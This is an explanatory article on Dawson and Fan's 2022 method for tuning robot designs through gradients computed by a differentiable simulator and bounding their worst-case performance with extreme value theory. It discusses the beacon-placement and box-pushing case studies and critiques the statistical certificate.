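# Charles Dawson and Chuchu Fan's method for optimising and certifying robot designs with differentiable programming

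## What problem were Dawson and Fan trying to solve?

Robot design optimisation uses numerical methods to choose the adjustable quantities in a robot, such as the positions of its sensors, how strongly its controller reacts to an error, or the weights of its neural networks. Engineers usually set these by hand. They build a simulation, run it, change a few numbers and run it again. In *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, Dawson and Fan (2022) proposed a way to automate this process. Their method uses gradients computed through a simulation of the whole robot to improve its design, then estimates statistically how badly the finished design could perform.

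Charles Dawson was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he and his adviser, Chuchu Fan, presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2022. Fan runs MIT's Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM). Her background is in formal methods, techniques for proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. "At REALM, we give every machine learning algorithm a proof," she said in MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023). In the paper's title, "certifiable" refers to a statistical estimate from simulated runs, which is weaker than the proof a reader who knows the lab might expect. Dawson lists a framework of this kind as the first of four contributions in his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to*.

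Dawson and Fan took the idea from other branches of engineering. A mechanical engineer draws a part with computer-aided design (CAD) software and then checks it with finite-element analysis, which computes how a structure responds to loads. CAD alone would not show whether the part holds. Dawson gave the example of a wind turbine in MIT News' *MIT engineers devise a recipe for improving any autonomous robotic system*, and said that autonomous systems lack such tools. He and Fan wanted one tool that improves a design and also checks it, which is why their paper has two halves.

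Engineers use a simulation to answer "Given a design, what's the performance?", but Dawson also said he wanted to start from the performance and ask "what is the design that gets us there?" This describes the goal fairly but slightly overstates what the method does. The user supplies a starting design and a way of scoring it, and the software takes small steps towards a better score, as Dawson said in the same interview. The user doesn't specify a target performance and receive a design that meets it, and the software may well stop at a design that is better only than those similar to it.

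### Why existing tools fell short

Dawson and Fan name two obstacles, the first of which is complexity. A robot combines sensing, perception, navigation, control and hardware, and commercial tools cover these one at a time (for example, Simulink for controllers and SolidWorks for mechanical parts). The subsystems also affect each other, so the best setting for one depends on the settings of the rest. According to the notes to the published code, MIT-REALM's *architect_rss_22*, engineers traditionally design the hardware, write the software for it, and go back and forth until the result is good enough. This process doesn't guarantee that they find the best combination.

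Complexity can mean many subsystems or many parameters, and the paper's two test problems separate these. The first, a wheeled robot that finds its way using radio or acoustic beacons, has five subsystems but only six quantities to tune. The second, a pair of robots pushing a box, has three subsystems and 454 quantities, nearly all of them neural-network weights. (MIT News described the box problem as having more subsystems as well, which is the wrong way round.)

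The second obstacle is uncertainty. Designers cannot fully specify in advance the conditions a robot will meet, and because robots interact with their surroundings in nonlinear ways, it is hard to work out by hand how a given amount of sensor noise or friction will affect performance. A design tuned on a single simulated run may work poorly under other conditions.

Most earlier design tools narrowed the problem to one type of robot or one part of it. In *Computational Multicopter Design*, Du, Schulz and colleagues (2016) let non-experts assemble a drone from propellers, motors and carbon-fibre rods, and optimised its shape and controller together, but only for multicopters. In *Interactive Robogami*, Schulz, Sung and colleagues (2017) built a design tool for ground robots. The closest precedent for the beacon problem comes from researchers at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago,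 who jointly optimised the placement of sensors and the method of inferring a location from their noisy readings, as TTIC's *Neural Approaches to Robot Co-Optimization* describes. Dawson and Fan's version adds the navigation and control that depend on the inferred location, and scores the beacon placement by the outcome of the whole drive.

Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026) repeat the complaint about single-purpose tools in *Draft*. They write that methods for designing a robot's body and controller together still either rely on model generators for one platform or lack the real-world data to show that their designs are plausible. Their tool generates simulation models for a wide range of jointed robots, but leaves the optimising to the engineer.

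Aerospace engineers had been working on the general problem for much longer, under the name multidisciplinary design optimisation. One of its first applications was the aircraft wing, where aerodynamics, structure and control all affect each other. In their survey of the field, *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, Martins and Lambe write that its main motivation is that a system's performance depends on the interactions between disciplines as well as on each discipline alone. The two approaches are mathematically close, since the survey and Dawson and Fan's work both concentrate on a single objective and continuous variables. Much of the aerospace literature concerns how to coordinate separate analysis programs that need each other's outputs as inputs. Dawson and Fan largely avoid that difficulty by modelling the whole robot as one program that steps through time.

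Dawson and Fan claim to differ from the aerospace tradition in analysing robustness statistically and in using differentiable programming, which means writing the simulator so that software can compute the derivatives of its output automatically. The second difference has since narrowed. Sharpe (2024), whose earlier aircraft-design software they cite as an inspiration, proposed automatic transformations of code as a foundation for multidisciplinary design optimisation itself.

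### The five parts of a design problem

To be general, the tool needs a description of "a design problem" that fits a beacon layout as well as a box-pushing strategy. Dawson and Fan use five components:

- **Design parameters**, $\theta$: the continuous quantities the designer can choose, such as sensor positions or controller gains.
- **Exogenous parameters**, $\phi$: the quantities the designer cannot choose, such as wind or sensor noise. The method treats them as random draws from a distribution $\Phi$.
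- **Simulator**, $S$: a program that takes $\theta$ and $\phi$ and returns a trace, the list of the system's states at each of $T$ time steps.
- **Cost**, $J$: a function that turns the trace into a single number, where lower is better.
- **Constraints**, $c_i$: conditions of the form $c_i(\theta) \geq 0$ that any acceptable design must satisfy.

The cost of design $\theta$ under conditions $\phi$ is $J(S(\theta, \phi))$. Since $\phi$ varies, a design has a spread of costs.

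The simulator must be deterministic. A simulation of a noisy sensor would ordinarily call a random-number generator as it ran, but Dawson and Fan require the user to draw all the random numbers beforehand and pass them in as part of $\phi$. The simulation still includes noise, but the same $\theta$ and $\phi$ always give the same cost. This lets the optimiser hold the conditions fixed and see how the cost responds to a change in the design, and it lets the user certify a design by holding it fixed and varying the conditions. If the simulator kept some randomness of its own, one couldn't tell whether a change in cost came from the design, the conditions or chance.

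Dawson and Fan assume only that one can draw independent samples from the distribution $\Phi$. It need not be Gaussian, and the user doesn't need a formula for its density. This makes the method easy to apply, but they acknowledge that capturing rare events takes a great many samples if sampling is the only access to $\Phi$. Somebody must also choose what to sample from, and any conclusion about robustness is relative to that choice.

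Exogenous parameters can include deliberate choices as well as noise. In the box problem, the user will choose where the box should end up, but the designer doesn't know that position yet, so it goes into $\phi$ along with the friction coefficients. Optimising over many sampled target positions then produces a strategy that should work for whichever one the user picks.

### The wheeled robot

In the beacon problem, for example, a small wheeled robot must drive between two obstacles to a goal. It cannot observe its position directly. At each step it receives three noisy readings: the squared distance to each of two beacons, and its own heading from an inertial sensor. The designer chooses six parameters, which are the two coordinates of each beacon and two gains for the feedback controller. Each beacon must lie within a rectangle measuring three metres by two.

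The simulation runs for 60 steps of half a second each. It has $3 + 6 \times 60 = 363$ exogenous parameters, all Gaussian. Three give the robot's initial state (two coordinates and a heading), and each step adds three for error in the robot's motion and three for error in its readings. The noise on the first beacon's readings has ten times the variance of the noise on the second's, so the two beacons are not interchangeable.

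At each step of the simulation, a navigation function, which is low at the goal and rises near obstacles, supplies a collision-free path from the robot's estimated position. The feedback controller turns that path into a forward speed and a turning rate, and the simulator moves the robot accordingly, with some error. An extended Kalman filter then predicts the new position from the previous estimate and the commands, and corrects the prediction with the new readings, giving more weight to whichever has the lower expected error. To do this, the filter approximates the equations of motion and measurement as linear around the current estimate. The next step starts from the corrected estimate.

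Because of the loop, one cannot sensibly tune the parts separately. A distance reading gives good information about how far the robot is from the beacon, but almost none about its position sideways to the line between them. If both beacons lie in roughly the same direction, sideways errors can build up. The controller then steers from a wrong estimate and takes the robot somewhere else, where the beacons' geometry is different again. Moving a beacon therefore changes the whole drive, and the best controller gains may change too.

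The cost combines three aims:

$$J = 100\,\overline{e^2} + \overline{d^2} + 0.1\left(\overline{V} + V_{\max}\right)$$

A bar means the average over the 60 steps. At each step, $d$ is the gap between the robot's true state and the goal, and $e$ is the gap between the true state and the filter's estimate. $V$ is the value of the navigation function at each step, and $V_{\max}$ is its highest value in the run. The first term penalises estimation error and the second penalises distance from the goal. The two terms in $V$ penalise closeness to obstacles, one on average and the other at the worst moment.

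The weights determine what the optimiser counts as an improvement. The obstacle part of $V$ is 0.05 divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle. A position estimate that is wrong by 10 cm throughout the run adds 1 to the cost, while driving 10 cm from an obstacle throughout adds at most 0.1. So this cost function mostly rewards accurate position estimates, on the reasonable assumption that a robot with an accurate estimate will get through the gap.

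### What the formulation leaves out

Dawson and Fan call their view of engineering design "deliberately narrow". Their method tunes the parameters of a system whose structure someone has already chosen. In the beacon problem, a person decided to use beacons and a Kalman filter, and also wrote the simulator and the cost function. Dawson and Fan defend this as a division of labour in which their software, Architect, does the tuning and the designer keeps the creative decisions. The formulation also takes the simulator as given. If the real robot differs from it in some way that $\phi$ does not represent, neither the optimiser nor the certificate will account for the difference.

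The method also cannot make discrete choices. The optimiser can move a beacon, but it cannot add a third one or swap one for a camera, because there is no gradient between two beacons and three. Dawson and Fan left this to future work, and researchers have since found ways round it for particular kinds of robot. In *COSMIC*, Guo and Wang (2026) design robots from a lattice of struts, each of which can be absent, a passive support or an actuator. They replace this choice with a continuous mixture of the three options, use gradients to optimise the mixture and the controller together, and penalise in-between values so that each strut ends up close to one of the options.

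The last omission matters most for safety. Constraints can depend only on the design parameters, so a user can require that a beacon stay inside its rectangle but cannot require that the robot avoid the obstacles under every condition, or even under 99% of them. Whether the robot hits something also depends on the noise, which is part of $\phi$. Collision avoidance therefore appears in the cost, where the optimiser can trade it against accuracy and progress towards the goal. As a result, a design can satisfy every constraint even if the robot hits an obstacle for some draws of $\phi$.

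## How does the method find a better design, and what did it achieve?

Because a design's cost varies with the conditions, Dawson and Fan minimise the average cost plus a penalty on its variance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\right] + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_{\phi}\left[J\right] \quad \text{subject to } c_i(\theta) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Here $J$ is short for $J(S(\theta,\phi))$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises a design whose performance depends on the conditions. The software estimates both terms by drawing $N$ sets of conditions from $\Phi$ and simulating the design under each, which gives costs $J_1, \dots, J_N$ with mean $\bar J$:

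$$\hat F(\theta) = \bar J + \frac{\lambda}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(J_i - \bar J\right)^2$$

Both case studies use $N = 512$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. With the 512 sampled conditions held fixed, standard optimisation software can minimise $\hat F$.

### Computing the gradient

The optimiser uses the gradient of $\hat F$, the rate at which $\hat F$ changes with each design parameter. Automatic differentiation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule to every operation in the program. For example, a program might compute $a = 2\theta$ and then $y = a^2$. At $\theta = 3$, $a = 6$ and $y = 36$. Automatic differentiation can work backwards from $y$, which changes $2a = 12$ times as fast as $a$, while $a$ changes twice as fast as $\theta$, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $\theta$ is $12 \times 2 = 24$.

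A robot simulator has far more operations, but the procedure is the same. Let $s_t$ be everything the simulation carries from one time step to the next. In the beacon problem, this includes the robot's true state and the Kalman filter's estimate of it. The software then does the following:

1. It runs the simulation forward to step $T$ and stores the intermediate values.
2. It computes how the cost depends directly on the last state, $g_T = \partial J/\partial s_T$.
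3. It goes back one step at a time, adding each state's direct effect on the cost to its effect through the next state: $g_t = \partial J/\partial s_t + (\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t)^{\top} g_{t+1}$.
4. It adds up the effect of the design parameters at every step: $\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t (\partial s_{t+1}/\partial \theta)^{\top} g_{t+1}$.

Step 3 accounts for delayed effects, such as how moving a beacon affects the rest of the drive. The user has to write the simulator and cost function in a framework that supports this procedure, in this case the Python library JAX.

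The software repeats the process for all 512 conditions and combines the results:

$$\nabla \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 + \frac{2\lambda N}{N-1}\left(J_i - \bar J\right)\right]\nabla_\theta J_i$$

Because of the variance penalty, runs with above-average cost get more weight.

An off-the-shelf algorithm called L-BFGS-B then chooses the step. It uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves, which usually gives a better step than following the steepest slope. It also handles upper and lower bounds on each parameter, such as the sides of the rectangle that must contain the beacons. For more complicated constraints, Dawson and Fan suggest sequential quadratic programming or interior-point methods, and their software can call several such optimisers.

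### How much time do exact gradients save?

An alternative is finite differences, which reruns the simulation with a parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in cost by the difference between the two parameter values. With $n$ parameters and $N$ conditions, this takes $2nN$ extra simulations per optimisation step. Automatic differentiation takes one forward and one backward pass per condition, regardless of the number of parameters.

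| | Beacon placement | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Design parameters | 6 | 454 |
| Extra simulations per step with finite differences | 6,144 | 464,896 |
| Extra simulations per sampled condition | 12 | 908 |
| Running time with automatic differentiation | 3 min 34 s | 45 min 32 s |
| Measured gain in speed | about 1.5 times (32% less time) | nearly 19 times |
| Implied running time with finite differences | about 5 min 15 s | about 14 hours |

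Dawson and Fan measured these gains by solving each problem again with finite differences, keeping the settings and random seed the same. Their abstract rounds the second gain up to 20. The gains are much smaller than one would expect from the simulation counts.

One reason is that each differentiated run takes longer. Dawson, Parashar and Fan later timed simulations with and without automatic differentiation on a range of robotics and power-grid tasks in *RADIUM* (2024), and found that it multiplied the running time by 1.1 to 4.7. If the overhead was similar in 2022, it would still leave gains of at least 2.5 times and 190 times, so it can't be the whole explanation. JAX can run many simulations in parallel, so the extra ones would add less time than if they ran one after another. The running times may also include fixed overheads such as compiling the program, and the two methods may not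 take the same number of steps. The 2022 paper doesn't break the times down, so it's unclear how much each of these matters.

MIT News reported that the new method took five minutes on the beacon problem, against 15 for conventional methods. That is a larger gain than the paper's figure of 32%, which is safer to use because it comes from a described experiment.

Fan also told MIT News that with more parameters the tool "can save exponentially more time", because the choice of parameters is combinatorial. Compared with finite differences, this is wrong. The count $2nN$ is linear in $n$, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of simulations saved. The measured gain grew even more slowly. The box problem has 76 times as many parameters as the beacon problem, but its relative speed-up was only about 13 times as large, though this is a rough check because the problems differ.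 Fan's remark would be true of an exhaustive search, where trying ten values for each of six parameters takes a million combinations and each further parameter multiplies that by ten. But neither method in the paper searches this way.

Gradient-free methods can also scale better than finite differences. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) compared gradients with evolution strategies, which try random variations and move towards the ones that do well, for driving a simulated wheeled robot past a box. With 30 parameters, the two took similar amounts of time to solve one problem, although evolution strategies used about 1,800 simulated runs and the gradient method used 50 forward-and-backward passes. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold, to 300, only doubled the runs that evolution strategies needed, and did not change the amount of computation that the gradient method needed. So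 the advantage of gradients does grow with the number of parameters, but it grew slowly in this test.

Automatic differentiation also found a beacon design with lower average cost and lower variance than the other method. On the box problem, the two methods reached similar results.

### Placing the beacons

The beacon optimisation ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Dawson and Fan report an 8.4-fold improvement over the initial design. In simulation, the initial beacon positions let estimation errors build up until the robot drifted away from its goal. The optimiser moved the beacons to the side, which removed the drift.

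The 8.4 figure measures the optimiser's improvement on one poor starting design, and its size depends on how poor that design was. There is no comparison with a layout chosen by an experienced engineer, so the figure does not measure how much the optimiser would add to good engineering practice.

They then tested both designs on a Turtlebot 3, a small research robot, with the two obstacles recreated in the laboratory. The robot ended about 10 cm from the target with the initial design and within 5 cm with the optimised one. Their only further tuning was to raise the control frequency from 2 to 10 updates per second. However, they used no physical beacons. Dawson and Fan worked out the robot's position from its wheel odometry and laser scanner, calculated the distances the beacons would have measured, and gave the robot only those distances. The experiment therefore included real motion errors,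 but not the faults of real radio or acoustic beacons.

### Pushing the box

In the second problem, two wheeled robots must push a box to a target position and orientation. Each robot has a curved path that starts at the robot and ends at a fixed offset from where the box should go. A small neural network takes the positions of the robots and the target, all relative to the box, and sets the middle control point that bends each path. A feedback controller with two gains then steers the robots along the paths. The 454 design parameters are these two gains and the network's 452 weights and biases.

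There are 13 exogenous parameters:

- three friction coefficients (robot on ground, box on ground, and robot against box)
- the mass of the box, between 0.9 and 1.1 kg
- the target, up to 0.5 m away along each axis and rotated by up to 45 degrees
- the starting position and heading of each robot (six numbers)

After half a second for the robots and box to settle, the simulation runs for four seconds in steps of 0.01 s. The cost is the squared error in the box's final position plus the squared error in its angle, in radians.

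Dawson and Fan model contact with a penalty method. The simulated robot can sink slightly into the box, and a damped spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre pushes the two apart. Friction in their model rises in proportion to the sliding speed up to 0.3 m/s and stays constant above that. Real dry friction changes almost abruptly with sliding speed, since it fully resists a push before the object moves.

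Optimisation improved performance by 44% and reduced the average cost to 0.0964. Leaving the box where it was would give an average cost of about 0.37, given the range of targets. If the 44% refers to average cost, the untrained network already had an average cost of about 0.17, presumably because every path ends near the target whatever the network does. The final design is clearly better than this but still imprecise, since a cost of 0.0964 corresponds to a position error of 31 cm if the angle is perfect, or an angle error of 18 degrees if the position is perfect.

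The optimised strategy also worked on two Turtlebots, with an overhead camera tracking the robots and the box, and again needed no further tuning. But the paper reports no failure rate over repeated hardware trials for either problem, so the experiments show that the designs can work outside simulation, not how often. Two years later, Dawson and colleagues reported such a rate for a driving policy on a one-tenth-scale car. The policy failed in 25% of 20 hardware trials before they improved it and 5% afterwards, compared with 4.4% and 0.6% in simulation. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a success rate in simulation will hold on the real robot.

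### When exact gradients mislead

An exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change. If the cost jumps, or changes steeply over a very short distance, the gradient can poorly predict the effect of a step of ordinary size.

In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues studied this problem by comparing two ways to estimate the gradient of an average cost. One averages exact gradients over random conditions, as Dawson and Fan do. The other adds random perturbations and uses only the resulting costs. Suppose the cost is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, as when a ball either clears a wall or hits it. The slope is zero on both sides, so averaging exact gradients gives zero regardless of the number of samples. But changing the design changes how often the ball hits the wall, and the perturbation method detects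 this.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the cost continuous, but it may not help in practice. Suppose one run in a thousand lands on the ramp and has a gradient of 1,000, and the rest have a gradient of zero. The true average is 1. But about 60% of the time, no run in a batch of 512 lands on the ramp. The estimate is then zero, and the user can't detect the error from the spread of the samples because they are all identical. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and show that it arises when a simulator approximates dry friction closely.

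Stiff contact causes a different problem by making the exact gradients vary widely from run to run. In a test where one block pushes another through a spring, Suh and colleagues found that exact gradients did better than perturbations with a spring constant of 10 but worse with 1,000. In other examples, the two methods settled in different local minima, so running them longer would not have closed the gap between their results.

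Dawson and Fan were aware of this objection and cite their comparison with finite differences as evidence that exact gradients are the right choice. I don't think that comparison can settle the question, because finite differences with a small step approximate the same local slope and so should go wrong in the same places. A comparison with random perturbations large enough to reach across a jump would have been more informative.

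Their box problem probably avoids the worst of these effects because its contact model is soft. At full friction, a single robot pushing a 1 kg box along the ground would sink about 1.6 cm into the box. Even the farthest target requires an average speed of only 0.18 m/s, so the box probably spends much of its slide below 0.3 m/s, where the model understates friction. This softness makes the gradients smoother but the model less realistic.

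Dawson and colleagues found another source of trouble besides contact when they extended their approach to robots that steer by camera, which involved differentiating through rendered images. These images change abruptly when one object hides another. An existing gradient-based method did no better on these tasks than a gradient-free one, which they attribute to poor gradients from the renderer. Their own method performed better, partly because it can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient.

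### Newer work on gradients through contact

In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) later traced the errors in penalty-based simulators to the time step. A stiff collision ends so quickly that a fixed step approximates it poorly, and the program's exact derivative is then the derivative of a poor approximation. Their simulator takes shorter steps during collisions. Objects that never touch also produce no gradient to bring them together, so they add a small artificial force between separated objects when computing gradients, but not in the simulation itself.

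It is less clear how often bias, rather than noise, is the main obstacle. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the 2022 tests and confirmed that exact gradients fail at discontinuities. But on standard simulated control tasks, they got strong results just by mixing the two kinds of estimate at each time step, with more weight on the less noisy one. This suggests that noise was the main difficulty on those tasks.

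Softening the contact, as in the box problem, can also cause problems on real robots. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, then moved the policies to a different simulator. The robot fell in all 20 runs with the softest contact and in none with the stiffest. To make stiff contact trainable, they simulate ten slightly different versions of each hard impact and average them. Ordinary gradient training stalled without this averaging, but with it needed less than a tenth of the samples used by a standard gradient-free method. The policies also worked on a physical humanoid.

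Kučera and Zimmermann changed the simulator instead. None of the six differentiable simulators they surveyed gave clean gradients through stiff contact with a box. Their simulator solves for the contact forces at each step and differentiates the solution. It succeeded in all 25 trials of the driving task, while two established simulators succeeded in 16% and 8% of trials. On a ten-second drive over rough terrain, however, the full gradient gave no usable direction, and they had to leave part of it out. Their method also doesn't carry gradients through the moment when a contact begins or ends, which can matter for a robot that has to drive up to a box before pushing it, though not for a wheel that stays on the ground.

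## What does the certificate promise, and is it sound?

After optimising a design, Dawson and Fan want to know how high its cost could go under conditions they haven't simulated, and how much the cost could change when the conditions change. More simulations alone can't settle this, because they show only the worst result so far. Dawson and Fan use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the size of rare events from a limited record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

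### Extrapolating from the worst run in each batch

Suppose someone simulates a design $N$ times under independently drawn conditions and notes the highest cost, $M_N$. This is a block maximum. Another batch would give a different one, so block maxima have a distribution of their own. The extremal types theorem restricts what this distribution can look like when $N$ is large. If there are constants $a_N > 0$ and $b_N$ for which $(M_N - b_N)/a_N$ approaches a non-degenerate limit (one that isn't concentrated on a single value), then that limit is a generalised extreme value distribution:

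$$G(z) = e^{-u^{-1/\xi}}, \qquad \text{where } u = 1 + \frac{\xi\,(z-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

$G(z)$ is the probability that the maximum is at most $z$. The location $\mu$ shifts the distribution, the scale $\sigma$ sets its width, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly its upper tail dies away. (At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma})$, the Gumbel distribution.) In practice one fits the formula directly to the maxima, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ absorb the two constants. The theorem is useful because one needs to estimate only three numbers for any cost distribution that meets the condition about the limit. A pass-or-fail cost of 0 or 1, for example, does not meet it.

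If $\xi$ is negative, $u$ reaches zero at $z = \mu - \sigma/\xi$, and the maximum can't exceed this value. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\xi = -0.2$, the ceiling is 1.5. If $\xi$ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling and we can only give a high quantile. With $\xi = +0.2$ and the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the 97% quantile is about 1.51, close to the ceiling in the first example, but 3% of block maxima exceed it and one in a thousand exceeds 2.49.

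Dawson and Fan's algorithm for the worst-case cost has five steps:

1. Simulate the design in $M$ batches of $N$ runs, drawing new conditions for every run.
2. Keep the highest cost in each batch and discard the rest.
3. Fit the distribution to the $M$ maxima by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best estimate.
4. Take the 97th percentile of each parameter's range.
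5. If the resulting $\xi$ is negative, report $\mu - \sigma/\xi$ as the maximum. Otherwise, report the 97th percentile of the distribution with these parameters.

The user can replace the cost with any other number computed from a run.

The second algorithm estimates the sensitivity constant $L$, the smallest number for which

$$|J(\phi_1) - J(\phi_2)| \le L\,\|\phi_1 - \phi_2\|$$

for every pair of conditions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, with the design held fixed. It draws two sets of conditions, simulates the design under both, and divides the difference in cost by the distance between the conditions. $L$ is the largest value this slope can take, so the algorithm collects the steepest slope in each batch of pairs and proceeds as before. Earlier versions of the technique assumed that $L$ was finite and fitted only distributions with negative $\xi$. Dawson and Fan dropped this assumption, so that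 their method also covers costs that jump.

Random pairs are usually far apart when there are many exogenous parameters, so they can miss a steep change over a short distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that an older method based on slopes between random pairs performed poorly on high-dimensional classifiers. This is less of a problem for Dawson and Fan, who apply their method to only three friction coefficients.

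### What the two analyses found

| | Beacon placement | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest error in the robot's estimate of its position during a run | Change in performance per unit change in friction |
| Batches | 1,000 batches of 1,000 runs | 500 batches of 1,000 pairs |
| 97% limit on $\xi$ | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| Reported figure, at the 97% level | 0.21 m | 0.63 |

Neither analysis produced a strict bound, because both limits on $\xi$ are positive. The data couldn't rule out positive values for the true shapes, but they don't show that the true shapes are positive.

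A true upper limit would have been surprising in the beacon example, because all the noise in that simulation is Gaussian and a Gaussian variable can be arbitrarily large. Even the initial error has no maximum, since the filter starts from the robot's average starting position and the robot's actual starting position differs from it by a Gaussian amount.

A negative shape parameter wouldn't have proved that a ceiling exists, either. The theorem describes a limit, and block maxima can approach it slowly. A Gaussian variable has no maximum and its limiting shape is zero, but the best-fitting shape for maxima from batches of 1,000 is about −0.08, which implies a ceiling at roughly 6.7 standard deviations. A Gaussian exceeds this value about once in 100 billion draws, so the error would rarely matter in practice, but it would still be wrong to call the value a maximum.

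Gaussian noise can't explain the box result, since each friction coefficient stays within a range 0.2 wide. One possible cause is the contact model, whose damping force switches on abruptly when a robot touches the box. A tiny change in friction could make contact begin one time step later and cause a jump in the outcome, which would make the slope unlimited.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, found unlimited slopes for a different reason, which was measurement noise. Two nearly identical measurements of a real robot can differ because of noise, and dividing by the tiny distance between them gives a huge slope. They fitted shapes of 0.62, 0.33 and 0.16 to data from three robots, one simulated and two physical, and concluded that slopes were useless for planning. They instead assumed bounded noise and used extreme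 value theory to estimate the largest gap between their model and the data. The robots stayed within the resulting limits in all 100 simulated runs and all 84 physical ones. Dawson and Fan avoid the noise problem because their simulator is deterministic and the two runs in a pair differ only in friction.

Friction conditions across the whole range differ by at most 0.35, so their figure of 0.63 would mean that performance changes by at most about 0.22. The paper gives the units as metres, which would make this 22 cm, although the cost in the box problem is a squared error.

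### What does 0.21 metres mean?

Dawson and Fan call 0.21 m a "high-confidence bound", and describe figures of this type as confidence limits on the maximum over unlimited runs. If the shape is positive, though, that maximum is infinite and no finite number can be a limit on it. The figure makes more sense as the 97th percentile of the maximum of 1,000 runs. If all 1,000 runs stay below 0.21 m with probability 0.97, a single run exceeds it with probability

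$$1 - 0.97^{1/1000} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 33,000, provided that the fit and the simulator are right.

The fit is uncertain. Each of the three 97% parameter limits has a 3% chance of being too low, so all three are high enough with at least 91% probability. If they are, 0.21 m is conservative, because raising any parameter raises the reported figure.

The analysis used a million runs, so about 30 of them should have exceeded a level with odds of 1 in 33,000. Dawson and Fan could therefore have estimated this level directly from the sorted results. Their fitted curve smooths the data at this level without extrapolating beyond them.

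### Do the tests show that the method is sound?

Dawson and Fan check their method with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between the distribution of the observed maxima and a fitted curve. They draw a pessimistic curve from the 97% parameter limits and an optimistic one from the 3% limits. For both problems, they reject the null hypothesis that the pessimistic curve underestimates the worst case (p = 0.034 for the beacons and 0.00007 for the box) and conclude that it doesn't.

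Rejecting the test's null hypothesis doesn't show that the pessimistic curve is safe. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability that a block maximum is at most $x$, and $G(x)$ the probability according to the curve. The curve is safe if $F(x) \geq G(x)$ everywhere, so that high maxima are never more common than it implies. The documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives the null hypothesis of this one-sided test as $F(x) \leq G(x)$ for all $x$, and the alternative as $F(x) > G(x)$ "for at least one x". Rejecting the null shows that the curve is pessimistic somewhere, but it could still be too optimistic in the upper tail.

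The gap is large enough for this to matter. In the beacon test, the largest gap in the safe direction was 0.041. Since $F$ can't exceed 1, a gap of that size can occur only where $G$ is 0.959 or lower. Dawson and Fan read off their 0.21 m where $G$ is 0.97, so the evidence comes from below the level they report. The box test has the same problem, with a gap of 0.0399.

Dawson and Fan also acknowledge that in the box problem the observed distribution "extends slightly beyond the estimated bounds in some regions". The tests still rejected the hypotheses that the pessimistic curve was too low and that the optimistic curve was too high. So a method can pass these tests even when its band doesn't contain all the data.

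Simulating another million runs and counting the errors above 0.21 m would test the claim more directly. About 30 or fewer such errors would support it.

### Bounds without a fitted curve

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive a guarantee from sorted results alone. If a run has probability $q$ of exceeding some cost, then $n$ independent runs all stay at or below that cost with probability $(1-q)^n$. With a million runs and $q$ equal to 3 in a million, this is about 5%. So we can be 95% confident that the probability of a new run exceeding the largest cost seen is at most about 3 in a million. The guarantee holds for a finite number of runs and needs no assumption about the distribution of the cost.

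Lower-ranked results give bounds on more common events. For the beacons, the 20th-largest error in a million runs would give a limit at the same 1-in-33,000 level as the 0.21 m figure, with more than 95% confidence. Bounding the quantile $\tau$ with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong takes at least $\ln\delta/\ln\tau$ runs, so a 95%-confidence bound on the 99th percentile takes at least 299. Vincent and colleagues recomputed their bounds 1,000 times for simulated robots, using 100 new runs each time, and the bounds held at least as often as the theory required.

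They also correct for a problem that arises when a designer compares several candidates and keeps the one with the lowest bound, which may be lowest because of a lucky sample. With 20 candidates and 95% confidence in each bound, confidence in the winner's bound can fall to 36%. They correct for this by requiring more confidence in each bound, about 99.7% in this case. The problem matters for Dawson and Fan too, because they want designers to move back and forth between optimising and certifying.

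However, no method can bound the maximum itself without an assumption about the tail. If a design fails catastrophically once in ten million runs, a million simulations would miss the failure about 90% of the time, and a curve fitted to the other runs would not reveal it. The statement about 3 in a million would still be true, because it allows for rare failures of any size.

### When is extrapolation worth the risk?

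Extrapolation is most useful for events too rare to appear in the sample. Supporting a 1-in-a-billion claim with 95% confidence from sorted results alone takes about three billion runs. Extreme value theory can produce an estimate from far fewer runs, if the tail beyond the data follows the fitted curve. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which assesses ways to reduce the testing that automated cars need, identifies this assumption as the only significant threat to the validity of extreme value analysis.

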